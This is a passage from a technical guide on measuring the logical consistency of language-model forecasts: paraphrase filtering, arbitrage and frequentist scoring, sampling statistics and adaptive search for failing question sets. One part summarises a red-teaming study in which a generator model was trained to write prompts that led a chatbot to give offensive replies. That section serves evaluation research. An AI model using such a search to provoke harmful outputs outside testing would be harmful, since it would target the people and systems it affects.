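The paper treats this agreement as evidence about the paraphrases that the filters kept. If people saw only those paraphrases, the disagreement rate, which ranges from 2% to 7.6%, is an estimate of $e$. The GSM8K questions had an average of 8.44 paraphrases each. If $e$ is 7.6% and faults are independent, $1-0.924^{8.44}$, or about 49%, of those questions have at least one faulty paraphrase.

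Most of those faults probably didn't affect the results. GPT-4.1 got some versions of a question right and others wrong in only 15% of the GSM8K sets, far fewer than 49%. A paraphrase can differ slightly in meaning and still have the same numerical answer, or the faults may cluster in a few questions. Judging how much a suite's faults matter requires measuring both $u$ and $e$.

Faghih and colleagues also tried a stricter check in which a second, newer model had to agree that a paraphrase was equivalent. This raised agreement with people on GSM8K from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The next table shows how often the result on the original question (right or wrong) differed from the majority result across that question's versions.

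| Tested model | One judge | Two judges (GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5) | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.66% | 1.35% | −49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% | −36% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.08% | −28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.70% | 12.77% | +1% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 17.70% | 18.78% | +6% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.34% | 22.53% | +1% |

Faghih and colleagues say their conclusions hold under the stricter filter. The overall pattern does hold, but the measured inconsistency of GPT-4.1-mini fell by half, while that of the weakest models hardly changed. The formula predicts this difference, since false alarms make up a larger share of the violations when a model has few real ones. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the stricter filter also reduced the average number of paraphrases to 7.30, and the fall for GPT-4.1-mini was only about 13 questions in 1,000.

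They also tried GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge. It rejected nearly half of the paraphrases that the first judge had accepted, leaving only 4.37 per question. People had disagreed with only 7.6% of the first judge's acceptances, so most of the paraphrases that GPT-5.4-mini rejected must have been valid. Yet this filter reduced GPT-4.1-mini's rate only to 2.18%, a smaller reduction than GPT-5 achieved with far fewer rejections. The number of paraphrases a judge rejects is therefore a poor guide to how well it finds the faulty ones.

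### Proving the relation with formal logic

A builder can have a program prove the relation instead of asking a model to judge it. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) does this for written arguments. A language model translates the text into logical formulas, and Z3, a program that works out whether a group of formulas can all be true together, checks the formulas. To prove that $P$ implies $Q$, Z3 looks for a case in which $P$ is true and $Q$ is false. If no such case exists, the implication holds.

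The same idea works for other relations. For a question $P$ and its supposed negation $N$, Z3 would search for a case where both are true, then for one where both are false. The second search would find a common fault described earlier, where an unclear outcome makes the answer to both questions no, but only if the translation includes "unclear" as a possible outcome.

The translation is the weak point, because Z3 checks the formulas but not whether they match the original text. Pei and colleagues compared their method with asking a language model directly. The ranges in the table cover GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each test used 120 to 203 examples.

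| Material | Model asked directly | Formal check | Formal check with added knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (artificial facts and rules) | 43.5–54.5% | 94.0–95.5% | 89.5–91.0% |
| FOLIO (logic problems in natural language) | 72.4–75.4% | 70.4–71.9% | 70.9–75.9% |
| Models' reasoning on MuSiQue questions | 55.0–64.2% | 70.0–71.7% | 74.2–78.3% |
| Models' reasoning on StrategyQA questions | 75.8–79.2% | 50.8–53.3% | 59.2–68.3% |

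The formal check is far better on ProofWriter's artificial text, about equal on FOLIO, and worse on StrategyQA. Forecasting questions are full of ordinary prose about official announcements and credible sources, so the ProofWriter result is unlikely to carry over to them. The models tested are from 2024, and newer ones may be better at translating text into formal logic.

In the last column, the translating model may add facts that the text leaves out. These facts often help when checking everyday reasoning, but they conflict with the consequence verifier's rule against extra assumptions. For example, the model could add that the world has 8 billion people, and Z3 would then prove the Asia example valid. A builder who wants to enforce the rule should turn this option off.

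### Choosing a filter

| Filter | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One model judge | Any relation and any subject | Its error rate is unknown until people check a sample |
| Several model judges | Suites for strong models, where a few invalid sets can dominate the results | Helps little if the judges make the same mistakes |
| Entailment classifier | A cheap first pass over paraphrases and consequences | Unreliable on complex logic |
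| Formal logic | Thresholds, dates and compound questions with simple parts | Errors in translating ordinary prose |
| People | Measuring how many faults the other filters missed | Too slow to check every set |

An entailment classifier can apply two of the consequence rules at once. $Q$ should follow from $P$, but $P$ should not follow from $Q$, because then the two would be equivalent. Pei and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these classifiers do poorly on complex logical structures unlike those in their training data, so they may also do poorly on a long paragraph of resolution criteria. Faghih and colleagues report only the combined result of their two filters, so the classifier's contribution is unclear.

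How much a second judge helps depends on whether its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Suppose that 20% of the sets are invalid before filtering, and that each judge misses one invalid set in five and wrongly rejects one valid set in twenty. One judge reduces $e$ to 5%. A second judge with independent mistakes reduces it to 1.1%, but a second judge that makes exactly the same mistakes leaves it at 5%. Real pairs of judges will fall in between, so it makes sense to choose the second from a different developer.

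A builder can test a filter with little work by planting faults. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ in a valid consequence set always makes it invalid, because the verifier has already ruled out equivalent pairs. Changing the deadline in one part of a compound question breaks most "both" and "either" sets. The share of planted faults the filter accepts estimates how many it misses, and the tested model's answers to those sets give a rough value for $u$. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so both estimates need some caution.

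### How many sets people need to check

People should check a random sample of the sets that passed all the other filters. If the invalid share is $e$, the chance of finding no invalid sets in a sample of $n$ is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit on $e$ at 95% confidence:

$$e_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

So finding no invalid sets in a sample of 100 shows only that $e$ is below about 3%. The next table gives the sample size needed to establish several upper limits on $e$, depending on how many invalid sets the sample contains.

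| To show that $e$ is below | No invalid sets found | 1 found | 2 found | 3 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 | 153 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 | 386 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |

The builder should choose the sample size and the permitted number of faults in advance, because extending the sample whenever a fault turns up makes the limit less reliable. If the true invalid share is 1%, the smallest sample (149) has only a 22% chance of containing no faults, so the check would usually fail to confirm that the share is below 2%.

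The right limit depends on how many false alarms the builder can accept. To keep them below a share $\phi$ of reported violations, the suite needs

$$e\;\le\;\frac{\phi v}{\phi v+(1-\phi)u}$$

With $v=5\%$ and $u=60\%$, keeping false alarms below a quarter of reported violations requires $e$ below 2.7%, and showing this takes a clean sample of 110 sets. Keeping them below a tenth requires $e$ below 0.9%, which takes a clean sample of about 330 sets. For a model with a real violation rate of 1%, keeping false alarms below a tenth would take a clean sample of about 1,600.

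At that point, checking the violations themselves takes less work. If a model has 525 violations in 5,000 sets, a random sample of 300 sets would include only about 30 of them. Checking 100 randomly chosen violations estimates the share of false alarms to within about 10 percentage points. The checkers shouldn't see the model's answers, since a strange pair of probabilities might lead them to look harder for a fault in the question. But each new model has different violations and needs a new check, whereas an estimate of $e$ stays valid as long as the suite doesn't change.

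A pooled sample can also hide one bad relation. If 30% of the sets for one relation are invalid and 1% for each of nine others, the overall share is only 3.9%, but the results for the bad relation may be worthless. Checking 59 sets for each of the ten relations takes 590 checks. If all the sets are valid, this shows that $e$ is below 5% for each relation. The sets should come from different base questions where possible, because sets with the same base question often have the same fault.

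People miss faults too. The "casualties" paraphrase, for example, passed the manual filter of Fluri and colleagues. If a reader overlooks one invalid set in five, finding none in a sample of 299 shows only that $e$ is below about 1.25%, so at least part of the sample needs a second reader.

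## Collecting answers and scoring violations

A model that gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6 has contradicted itself slightly. Before counting this as a violation, the test's builder needs to know how much the model's answers normally vary and how much they depend on how the questions are asked.

### Asking the questions

Each question should go to the tested model in a fresh context. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, for the probabilities of 14 related events. The answers were inconsistent when each question had its own session. When one prompt contained all 14 questions, the inconsistency nearly vanished, and what remained was about the size of rounding error. Separate sessions test whether people who ask related questions at different times get answers that agree, which a single prompt can't test because the model can see the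 whole list of numbers and make them fit together.

The prompt shouldn't encourage consistency either. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 write down the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes' rule violations rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. These two increases could be chance, because they come from 104 and 51 sets, but there is no sign that the improvement on negation carried over to the other two checks.

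Every question in a set should have exactly the same surrounding text, because small changes in wording can matter as much as the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar added a note to the prompt saying that the user's phone battery was at 70%, inconsistency rose significantly. It rose most when the note instead expressed optimism about the stock or a gut feeling of "around 70%". *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) also recommends giving the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

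A consistency test should also specify the answer format. Andrews and Sarkar accepted only a single number between 0 and 1, to four decimal places, and repeated the request if they got anything else. About 1% of their requests to GPT-OSS-120B needed a retry, mostly because of rate limits and provider errors. Refusals are a bigger concern, because excluding the sets a model refuses to answer changes the sample on which it is scored.

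When Paleka and colleagues tested models without written reasoning, they required them to return only a number. For tests with reasoning, they let the models write freely and used GPT-4o-mini to extract the probability, because a forced format might have made the reasoning worse. Anyone who does this should check some of the extracted numbers, since a misread number looks just like a contradiction.

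The paper's reasoning prompt contains an error that should be fixed before reuse. It says that the probability should be small "if you think it is unlikely the question resolves NO", which is backwards, though most models probably interpreted it as intended. The paper's descriptions of the input also differ. According to one appendix, forecasters see only a question's title and body, but the format printed in another includes the resolution date and, where available, the creation date. This matters for questions like the one about SpaceX and Mars, where the date field can contradict the deadline in the title.

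### Repeating the questions

Asking each question several times shows how much of an inconsistency is noise. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 or 0.6, chosen at random with equal chances, for an event and separately for its negation. In half of the runs, the two answers sum to 0.8 or 1.2 instead of 1, but both average 0.5 over many runs, which is consistent.

A builder can score each run and then average the scores, which shows how much inconsistency a single user would experience. Averaging the answers before scoring them shows how much inconsistency remains once the noise cancels out. Andrews and Sarkar tried both methods with five runs of GPT-OSS-120B. Averaging the answers first lowered the score only modestly, because 95% of them were identical in all five runs. The model's inconsistency was therefore mostly systematic.

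Repeated runs are still needed when the *temperature* (the amount of randomness in a model's choice of words) is set to zero. Fluri and colleagues found that the answers from OpenAI's models varied even at that setting, so they took the median of several runs.

### The arbitrage metric

Paleka and colleagues derive their main score by treating probabilities as prices. A forecast of 0.7 means that a contract paying $1 if the event happens can be bought or sold for 70 cents. If the model gives 0.7 to a question and 0.4 to its paraphrase, a trader can sell the expensive contract, buy the cheap one, and profit whatever happens. But if the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this forever and make an infinite profit from even the smallest inconsistency.

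They therefore assume a market maker whose prices move as the trader buys and sells. A trader who moves the price of a question from $f$ to $p$ earns

$$\log p-\log f \;\text{ if the answer is yes,}\qquad \log(1-p)-\log(1-f)\;\text{ if it is no,}$$

where log is the natural logarithm. These amounts are the improvement in the logarithmic score from replacing the forecast $f$ with $p$. The *arbitrage metric* $V$ is the largest total profit that the trader can guarantee on a question set:

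$$V=\max_{p_1,\dots,p_n}\;\min_{\omega}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{profit}_i(p_i,\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ stands for any combination of outcomes that the relation allows. A score of 0.02 means that some other set of forecasts would have had a logarithmic score at least 0.02 better, however the questions turned out.

For the paraphrase pair (0.7, 0.4), the trader moves both prices to the same value $p$. The total profit is $2\log p-\log(0.7\times 0.4)$ if the event happens and $2\log(1-p)-\log(0.3\times 0.6)$ if it doesn't. Raising $p$ increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where they are equal. This gives

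$$p=\frac{\sqrt{f(P)f(Q)}}{\sqrt{f(P)f(Q)}+\sqrt{(1-f(P))(1-f(Q))}}=\frac{0.529}{0.529+0.424}=0.555$$

and a profit of 0.095. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.232 on the question priced at 0.7 and gains 0.327 on the other. In general, the score for a paraphrase pair is

$$V_{\text{paraphrase}}=-2\log\left(\sqrt{f(P)f(Q)}+\sqrt{(1-f(P))(1-f(Q))}\right)$$

For negation, $1-f(\lnot P)$ is the probability of $P$ implied by the answer to the negated question, so it takes the place of $f(Q)$:

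$$V_{\text{negation}}=-2\log\left(\sqrt{f(P)(1-f(\lnot P))}+\sqrt{(1-f(P))f(\lnot P)}\right)$$

With answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the square roots are 0.447 and 0.548, and the score is 0.010. These answers correspond to giving the two main parties a combined 110% chance of winning the US presidency. Paleka and colleagues chose this case as their threshold and count any set scoring at least 0.01 as a violation.

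A conditional question is void if its condition fails, so a trade on it earns nothing. Suppose a model gives $P$ a probability of 0.6, $Q$ given $P$ 0.5, and both 0.45. The cond check requires 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for both, so 0.45 is too high. The trader's best prices are 0.641 for $P$, 0.580 for $Q$ given $P$, and their product, 0.372, for both.

| Outcome | Profit on $P$ | Profit on $Q$ given $P$ | Profit on "both" | Total |
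|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ and $Q$ happen | 0.0663 | 0.1486 | −0.1906 | 0.0243 |
| $P$ happens, $Q$ doesn't | 0.0663 | −0.1747 | 0.1327 | 0.0243 |
| $P$ doesn't happen | −0.1084 | 0 (void) | 0.1327 | 0.0243 |

The score is 0.024, more than twice the threshold. Writing $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the three answers, the general formula is

$$V_{\text{cond}}=-2\log\left(\sqrt{abc}+\sqrt{(1-ab)(1-c)}\right)$$

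This is the paraphrase formula applied to $ab$ and $c$. The check therefore treats the model as having given two probabilities for the same compound event, 0.45 directly and 0.30 through the conditional.

Paleka and colleagues solve the other relations numerically because the formulas become unwieldy. Their program moves the prices so that the profit in every possible outcome rises at the same rate, and stops when the prices are consistent. Anyone who writes such a program can test it on the three relations above, which have known answers.

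### The frequentist metric

The *frequentist metric* compares an inconsistency with the noise that a consistent forecaster might produce. This hypothetical forecaster simulates the world $n$ times for each question and reports the fraction of simulations in which the event happened. If the true probability is $p$, the reported fraction has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The forecaster runs new simulations for every question, so its answers can disagree slightly even though the simulator is consistent.

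For negation, the errors in the two answers add up. If $\sigma^2=1/n$, the sum of the answers differs from 1 by a random amount with standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{f(P)(1-f(P))+f(\lnot P)(1-f(\lnot P))}$$

This uses the model's forecasts in place of the true probabilities, which nobody knows. The score divides the observed gap by this square root, leaving out $\sigma$:

$$v_{\text{negation}}=\frac{|f(P)+f(\lnot P)-1|}{\sqrt{f(P)(1-f(P))+f(\lnot P)(1-f(\lnot P))+0.001}}$$

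The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both answers are 0 or 1.

For cond, an error in $a$ changes the product $ab$ by $b$ times as much, and an error in $b$ changes it by $a$ times as much. If the errors are small, their product is negligible, and the score is

$$v_{\text{cond}}=\frac{|ab-c|}{\sqrt{b^2a(1-a)+a^2b(1-b)+c(1-c)+0.001}}$$

In the example with answers of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.45, the gap is 0.15. The terms under the square root are 0.06, 0.09, 0.2475 and 0.001, so the score is 0.15 / 0.631 = 0.238.

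Paleka and colleagues set the threshold at 2.58 × 0.05 = 0.129. The 0.05 is $\sigma$ for a forecaster who runs 400 simulations, and 99% of a normal distribution lies within 2.58 standard deviations of its mean. The cond example exceeds this threshold, so it is a violation on this metric too.

The paper's main text gives a different threshold, a score at least as high as that of the pair (0.5, 0.6), which is 0.143. A set that scores between 0.129 and 0.143 counts as a violation under only one of the two thresholds, so a builder should report which one they used.

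The formula is also a little too strict for conditionals. If $P$ has a probability of 0.6, it happens in about 240 of 400 simulated worlds, so the forecaster would have only 240 worlds from which to estimate $Q$ given $P$, not the 400 that the formula assumes. Correcting for this would lower the score in the example from 0.238 to 0.222.

### Why a plain difference misleads

The negation pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) sum to 1.1 and 0.9, so both are off by 0.1. But in the second pair, the first answer implies an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second answer implies a 1% chance, an elevenfold disagreement. Fluri and colleagues scored negation by the sum's distance from 1, which gives the two pairs the same score. Both newer metrics give the second pair a higher score.

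| Check and answers | Plain gap | Arbitrage (threshold 0.01) | Frequentist (threshold 0.129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation: 0.5, 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.128 |
| Negation: 0.5, 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| Negation: 0.89, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.303 |
| Paraphrase: 0.7, 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.095 | 0.447 |
| Paraphrase: 0.001, 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.083 |
| Cond: 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.024 | 0.238 |
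| Cond: 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.008 | 0.095 |

Both metrics can still miss inconsistencies among small probabilities. A model that gives a disaster a probability of 1 in 1,000 under one wording and 1 in 100 under another passes both thresholds. So does a model that answers 0.01 to every question in a cond set. For suites about rare events, a builder should lower the thresholds or compare probabilities by their ratio.

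If a model answers 0 to a question and 1 to its paraphrase, the arbitrage score is infinite, and so is the average of any suite that contains the pair. The usual remedy is to replace extreme answers with a limit, but the score then depends on the limit chosen. The pair scores 5.5 with limits of 0.001 and 0.999, and 3.2 with limits of 0.01 and 0.99. On the frequentist metric, the pair scores 31.6, which would raise the average of 500 sets by 0.063. Reports should therefore always give the share of sets above the threshold alongside the average, because one extreme set hardly affects that share.

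### What the thresholds assume

The arbitrage threshold is a judgement about how large an inconsistency must be to matter. Paleka and colleagues chose $\sigma=0.05$ for the frequentist threshold so that the two would roughly agree, which makes it less objective than its basis in a hypothesis test suggests. They leave measuring the noise of actual models to future work.

If the noise is larger than assumed, a model with no systematic inconsistency can fail often. With $\sigma=0.05$, a forecast near 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.025, and noise alone causes about 1% of negation sets to fail. If the model's answers vary by twice as much, about 20% fail. These failures are still real contradictions that a user could run into, but they come from randomness, and averaging several runs would remove most of them. Repeating a few hundred questions is enough to estimate the noise and choose a suitable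 $\sigma$.

The thresholds also cause a problem when a model answers in round numbers. Many of its gaps will be exactly 0.05 or 0.10, and a gap of 0.10 near the middle of the scale is right at the limit, so a slightly different threshold could change the result for many sets at once. It is safer to report violation rates at two or three thresholds and check whether the ranking of the models changes.

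### Adding up scores from different relations

Fluri and colleagues' scores all run from 0 to 1 but measure different things. The monotonicity score depends only on the order of the five yearly forecasts. If a model predicts a slower 100-metre record for 2032 than for 2028 and gets the rest of the order right, the score is 0.05, whether the difference is a hundredth of a second or a whole second. Averaging this score with one that measures a gap between probabilities produces a number without a clear meaning.

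Arbitrage scores have a common unit, profit, so Paleka and colleagues can add them up across relations. The total depends on the number of sets, so they report averages. Their relations each have the same number of sets, so each has the same weight in the overall score. In a suite with 1,000 paraphrase sets and 100 cond sets, the overall score will mostly reflect paraphrase unless the builder averages within each relation first.

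Frequentist scores also share a unit, the number of standard deviations (up to the factor $\sigma$), but their scale differs from that of arbitrage scores. For small gaps in a negation or paraphrase pair, the arbitrage score is about half the square of the frequentist score. Doubling a gap therefore doubles the frequentist score but quadruples the arbitrage score, so large contradictions dominate an average of arbitrage scores.

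This helps to explain why training in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* reduced violations by 15% on the arbitrage metric but only 4% on the frequentist one. On the paraphrase check, the average frequentist score fell by 17%, from 0.157 to 0.131. Squaring the ratio of those scores predicts a fall of about 30% in the arbitrage score, close to the actual 33%. A percentage improvement in consistency therefore means little unless it is reported with the metric used.

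### Yes/no answers

With yes/no answers, a set either satisfies its relation or doesn't, so the natural score is the *violation rate*, the share of sets that fail. Rates for different relations aren't directly comparable because random answers violate some relations more often than others, failing 25% of consequence sets but 62.5% of and-or sets. A violation rate of 10% is 40% of the chance rate for consequence, but only 16% for and-or.

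A builder also has to decide whether to count violations per comparison or per person or question. The 5% rate in Fluri and colleagues' bail experiment is per suspect, and each suspect had ten altered versions. If each affected suspect received a contradictory decision on only one version, the rate per comparison would be 0.5%. Both rates are valid, but adding more versions of each question automatically raises the rate per person or per question.

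The model could also answer "undecided". If a worse record changes a refusal to "undecided", the result is harder to classify than a change to approval, so researchers should decide how to score it before anyone sees the answers.

### Free-text answers

Exact string matching would count "JFK" and "John F. Kennedy" as different answers, so free-text answers are usually scored by a second language model that judges whether two answers mean the same thing. This scorer's mistakes distort the measured violation rate. Suppose a model gives answers with different meanings to 5% of paraphrase pairs. If the scorer misses 5% of these differences and wrongly reports a difference in 3% of the matching pairs, the measured rate is 4.75% + 2.85% = 7.6%, and more than a third of the reported violations are false.

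The effect of a matching error depends on the relation being tested. If the scorer marks two matching answers as different, a paraphrase check reports a false violation. The same error hides a real violation in the open negation test of Yoon and colleagues, where the model is wrong if it repeats its first answer. Manual checks should therefore sample both pairs that the scorer marked as the same and pairs that it marked as different.

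Sampling many answers to each question gives more information than a single answer but makes matching harder. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, drew 16 answers to each question, had a language model group them by meaning, and used each group's share of the answers as the tested model's confidence in that answer. Grouping can go wrong even when each comparison seems reasonable. "New York" might match both "New York City" and "New York State", but those two don't match each other, so the groups may depend on which answers the scorer compares first.

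They also tried asking the model directly how confident it was. It nearly always said it was close to certain, which made it look consistent. One of their checks uses questions with two steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Answering the whole question can't be easier than answering the second step when the first answer is supplied. They report that the model violated this rule on 4.9% of questions when they asked for its confidence directly, compared with 31% when they used samples.

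Some of that 31% may be noise. If a model gives an answer half the time, that answer's share of 16 samples has a standard error of 0.125. Two such shares will differ by about 0.14 on average, even if the underlying rates are equal. Matta and colleagues found an average difference between paraphrases of 0.163, which is only slightly larger. Noise is smaller when most samples agree, so it may not explain the whole difference. Still, a check based on 16 samples needs a generous tolerance.

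A model that gives the same answer in 12 of 16 samples doesn't necessarily believe that the answer has a 75% chance of being right. Matta and colleagues state explicitly that they assume it does, and point out that a violation could mean that this assumption is false.

### Scoring many answers at once

Paleka and colleagues' metrics score one small set of answers at a time, while Andrews and Sarkar look for the most profitable combination of bets on a whole collection of events. Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and cap the total size of all bets at 1, which keeps the profit finite. The profit then equals the smallest number d for which all the answers can be made consistent by changing each one by at most d. For the negation pair (0.5, 0.6), each answer has to move by 0.05, so the profit is 0.05. Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage score for the same pair is 0.010, so results from the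 two metrics can't be compared.

A standard optimisation method called *linear programming* finds the best bets. Its main advantage is that it catches every contradiction among the answers. As Andrews explains, a score of zero means that some assignment of probabilities fits them all. The method would, for example, catch three answers that are consistent in pairs but not together, without anyone having to specify how the three are related.

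Because the prices are fixed, this metric has the same weakness near 0 and 1 as a plain difference. For example, the pair (0.89, 0.01) also scores 0.05. The score can't fall when a builder adds events, so comparisons between models are fair only on the same collection. The program also has to consider every combination of outcomes. Ten unrelated yes/no questions have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion.

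*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) keeps the fixed prices but lets the trader bet only on small groups of linked claims, which makes the calculation manageable again. It also adds bets between different formats of the same question. In models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, answers were close to consistent within one format, but bets across formats and on negations could guarantee profits of up to 0.15. A suite that uses only one format can't detect the inconsistency across formats. A builder can ask a sample of questions in a second format, score the pairs as paraphrases, and keep one format for the rest.

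He also found that, after training for consistency, the 7-billion-parameter model had almost no measured inconsistency but was nearly certain about most items. This resembles the model that always answers 1 and passes most checks, as do the saturated confidences that Matta and colleagues found. The share of answers below 0.05 or above 0.95 is easy to report and shows when a good score may come from this near-certainty.

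### Confidence intervals

The usual formula for the uncertainty of a violation rate assumes that the sets are independent. With 200 sets and a violation rate of 20%, it gives a 95% interval of about 5.5 percentage points either way. But if those sets come from 40 base questions, with five sets each, one badly understood question can cause five violations. The variance is then larger by a factor of

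$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of sets per base question and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of sets with the same base question. With $m=5$ and $\rho=0.3$, the factor is 2.2. The interval widens to about 8.2 points either way, as if there were only 91 independent sets.

The *cluster bootstrap* allows for this without an estimate of $\rho$. A program draws base questions at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the suite contains. It includes all the sets of each question, once per draw, and calculates the violation rate. The program repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. Andrews and Sarkar used 20,000 repetitions and drew whole dates rather than single stocks, because they had sampled their data by choosing random dates and then two random stocks on each date.

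Relations with two base questions complicate this because each set belongs to two groups. One solution is to draw the base questions as before, then weight each set by multiplying the number of times each of its two questions was drawn. A set counts twice if one of its questions was drawn twice and the other once, and it is left out if either question wasn't drawn. An interval for the overall score should use the same draw for every relation, since one base question often appears in several of them.

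When two models are compared, the interval should be for the difference between their scores on the same sets. Hard or faulty questions tend to affect both models, and much of that effect cancels in the difference. Using this method with only 50 dates, Andrews and Sarkar could distinguish 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models by their consistency.

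## Searching for question sets that a model fails

A *search* uses the tested model's answers to decide which question sets to write next, whereas the builder of a fixed suite chooses every set before the model answers any. The model should therefore fail later sets in a search more often than earlier ones. A search is better at finding the worst contradictions, including ones too rare to turn up in a few thousand ordinary sets, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

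In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model, the generator, write questions to open a conversation with a DeepMind chatbot. They used a classifier (a smaller model trained to sort texts) to detect offensive replies. When the generator wrote 500,000 questions without feedback, 3.7% of the chatbot's replies were offensive. After they trained the generator on the classifier's results, more than 40% were. The chatbot was the same both times, so the 40% reflects how well the generator found failures, not how the chatbot usually behaves.

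A low error rate on a fixed test suite doesn't rule out serious failures. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, tested a commercial program that rates the sentiment of a sentence. Tests from an earlier fixed suite had shown error rates of 4% and 0% on two of their topics, but people using their search tool found many failures in both. For example, the program rated "I really liked this place" as positive and "I really like this place" as neutral.

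Failures found by searching one model also make an unfair test for comparing it with another. Ribeiro and Lundberg collected failures from Microsoft's sentiment program and then ran the same tests on Google's. Google's program passed the tests about immigration, but one more round of searching found tests on that topic that it failed. Comparing the two programs on the original tests would have favoured Google's on immigration only because the search had targeted Microsoft's.

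To estimate a failure rate from a search, a builder has to identify a pattern in the failures and measure how often the model fails on new question sets that fit it. Suppose a search suggests that a model fails on negations of questions that resolve unclear cases to no. The builder randomly picks base questions with that rule and writes new negations. If 30% of all base questions have the rule and the model fails on 40% of the new sets, the pattern accounts for 12 percentage points of the model's overall violation rate on negation. The builder can't estimate the 40% from the original sets, because the search kept only sets that the model failed.

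### The search loop

A search repeats the same steps until it has used up its budget:

1. The generator writes candidate question sets, each with a stated relation.
2. A verifier rejects the sets that don't have the relation.
3. The tested model answers the remaining questions, each in a fresh context.
4. The scorer calculates a violation score for each set.
5. The program gives the generator some of the sets that failed, with their scores.
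6. The generator writes new candidates, and the loop starts again.

The second step can come later if checking takes a lot of work. Ribeiro and Lundberg's tool runs all the candidates first and sorts them by how badly the model fails them, so a person only has to read the top few. This works as long as the check comes before the fifth step, because the generator will imitate whatever the program shows it.

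It also helps to ask the failed questions again before the fifth step, because a search picks out high scores and some of those are high by chance. Most of the failures that Cho and colleagues reran didn't recur every time. If a new version of a model passes half of the questions the old version failed, it may not be better, since the old version might also pass many of them on a second try.

### Ways to drive the search

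The simplest method is to put past failures into the generator's prompt. Perez and colleagues added five earlier questions to each prompt, chosen at random with a strong preference for those that had drawn offensive replies. With their settings, a question whose reply the classifier scored 0.9 for offensiveness was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one whose reply scored 0.1. These prompts led to offensive replies more often than the original prompt did, and the questions were about as varied.

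Ribeiro and Lundberg used seven examples by default and tended to put the worst failures last, where they most influence what the model writes. One user's examples show how this gradually leads to a failure. The sentiment program gave "This is not good" a 0% chance of being positive. The next suggestions the user accepted were about pizza (28%) and escargot (60%). The program then gave "I didn't think the eggs were very good" a 94% chance of being positive.

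*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) includes a more specific prompt, which gives the generator a passage, a question and a model's faulty reasoning with the wrong step marked. The generator must then write five new questions that cause the same mistake but that the passage fully answers. This is a good way to find out how far a known error extends, but not to discover different ones.

An *evolutionary search* keeps the candidates with the highest scores, combines or slightly changes them, and repeats the process, all without a prompt. For forecasting questions, a change could be a new threshold, date or country. The same approach can select relations instead of questions, as in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing* (2025).

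*Reinforcement learning* trains the generator itself, making it more likely after each batch to produce the kinds of sets that earned a high reward. For a consistency test, the reward would be the violation score. This is the most powerful of these methods, but it requires a generator that the builder can train and a very large number of answers from the tested model. It also worsens both of the problems described below.

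### The chess experiment

The early evidence that searching finds more contradictions comes from chess. Fluri and colleagues used an evolutionary search to find positions that the engine Leela Chess Zero evaluates differently after a 180-degree rotation. They started with 1,000 random positions and scored each by how much the two evaluations differed. In each generation, they selected high-scoring positions, swapped pieces between pairs of them, and made small random changes, such as moving one piece to an empty square. After 20 generations, they started again with new random positions.

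They gave the evolutionary search and a random search the same budget of 50,000 positions. The table shows how many positions produced differences above various thresholds, on the engine's scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Evolutionary search, run 1 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.09% |
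| Evolutionary search, run 2 | 8.8% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Evolutionary search, run 3 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

Fluri and colleagues report up to nine times more failures, which matches the last column of the first run. The second run gives a factor of about 20, but 0.01% of 50,000 is only about five positions, so neither factor is precise. The evolutionary search found fewer small differences than the random search. This may be partly because it tested only one rotation, while their main chess experiment took the largest difference over seven transformations of each board.

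The failures may also be less varied than their number suggests, because many of the failing positions could be closely related. A full run of 20 generations uses 20,000 positions, so the budget covers only two and a half runs unless some stopped early.

Chess has a big advantage over generated questions because rotating these boards never changes the game, so the search can't produce an invalid set. A builder can get the same protection with forecasting questions by letting the search choose the topic and thresholds while ordinary code writes the implication. For example, the search could look for the stock, date and pair of prices at which a model most overestimates the probability of the less likely event.

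Searching with freely written relations is riskier. Paleka and colleagues call their checks "static" and propose an adversarial generator that would write checks the forecaster is likely to fail. They suggest it as a safeguard when training on consistency scores but did not run it.

### Cross-examining a single claim

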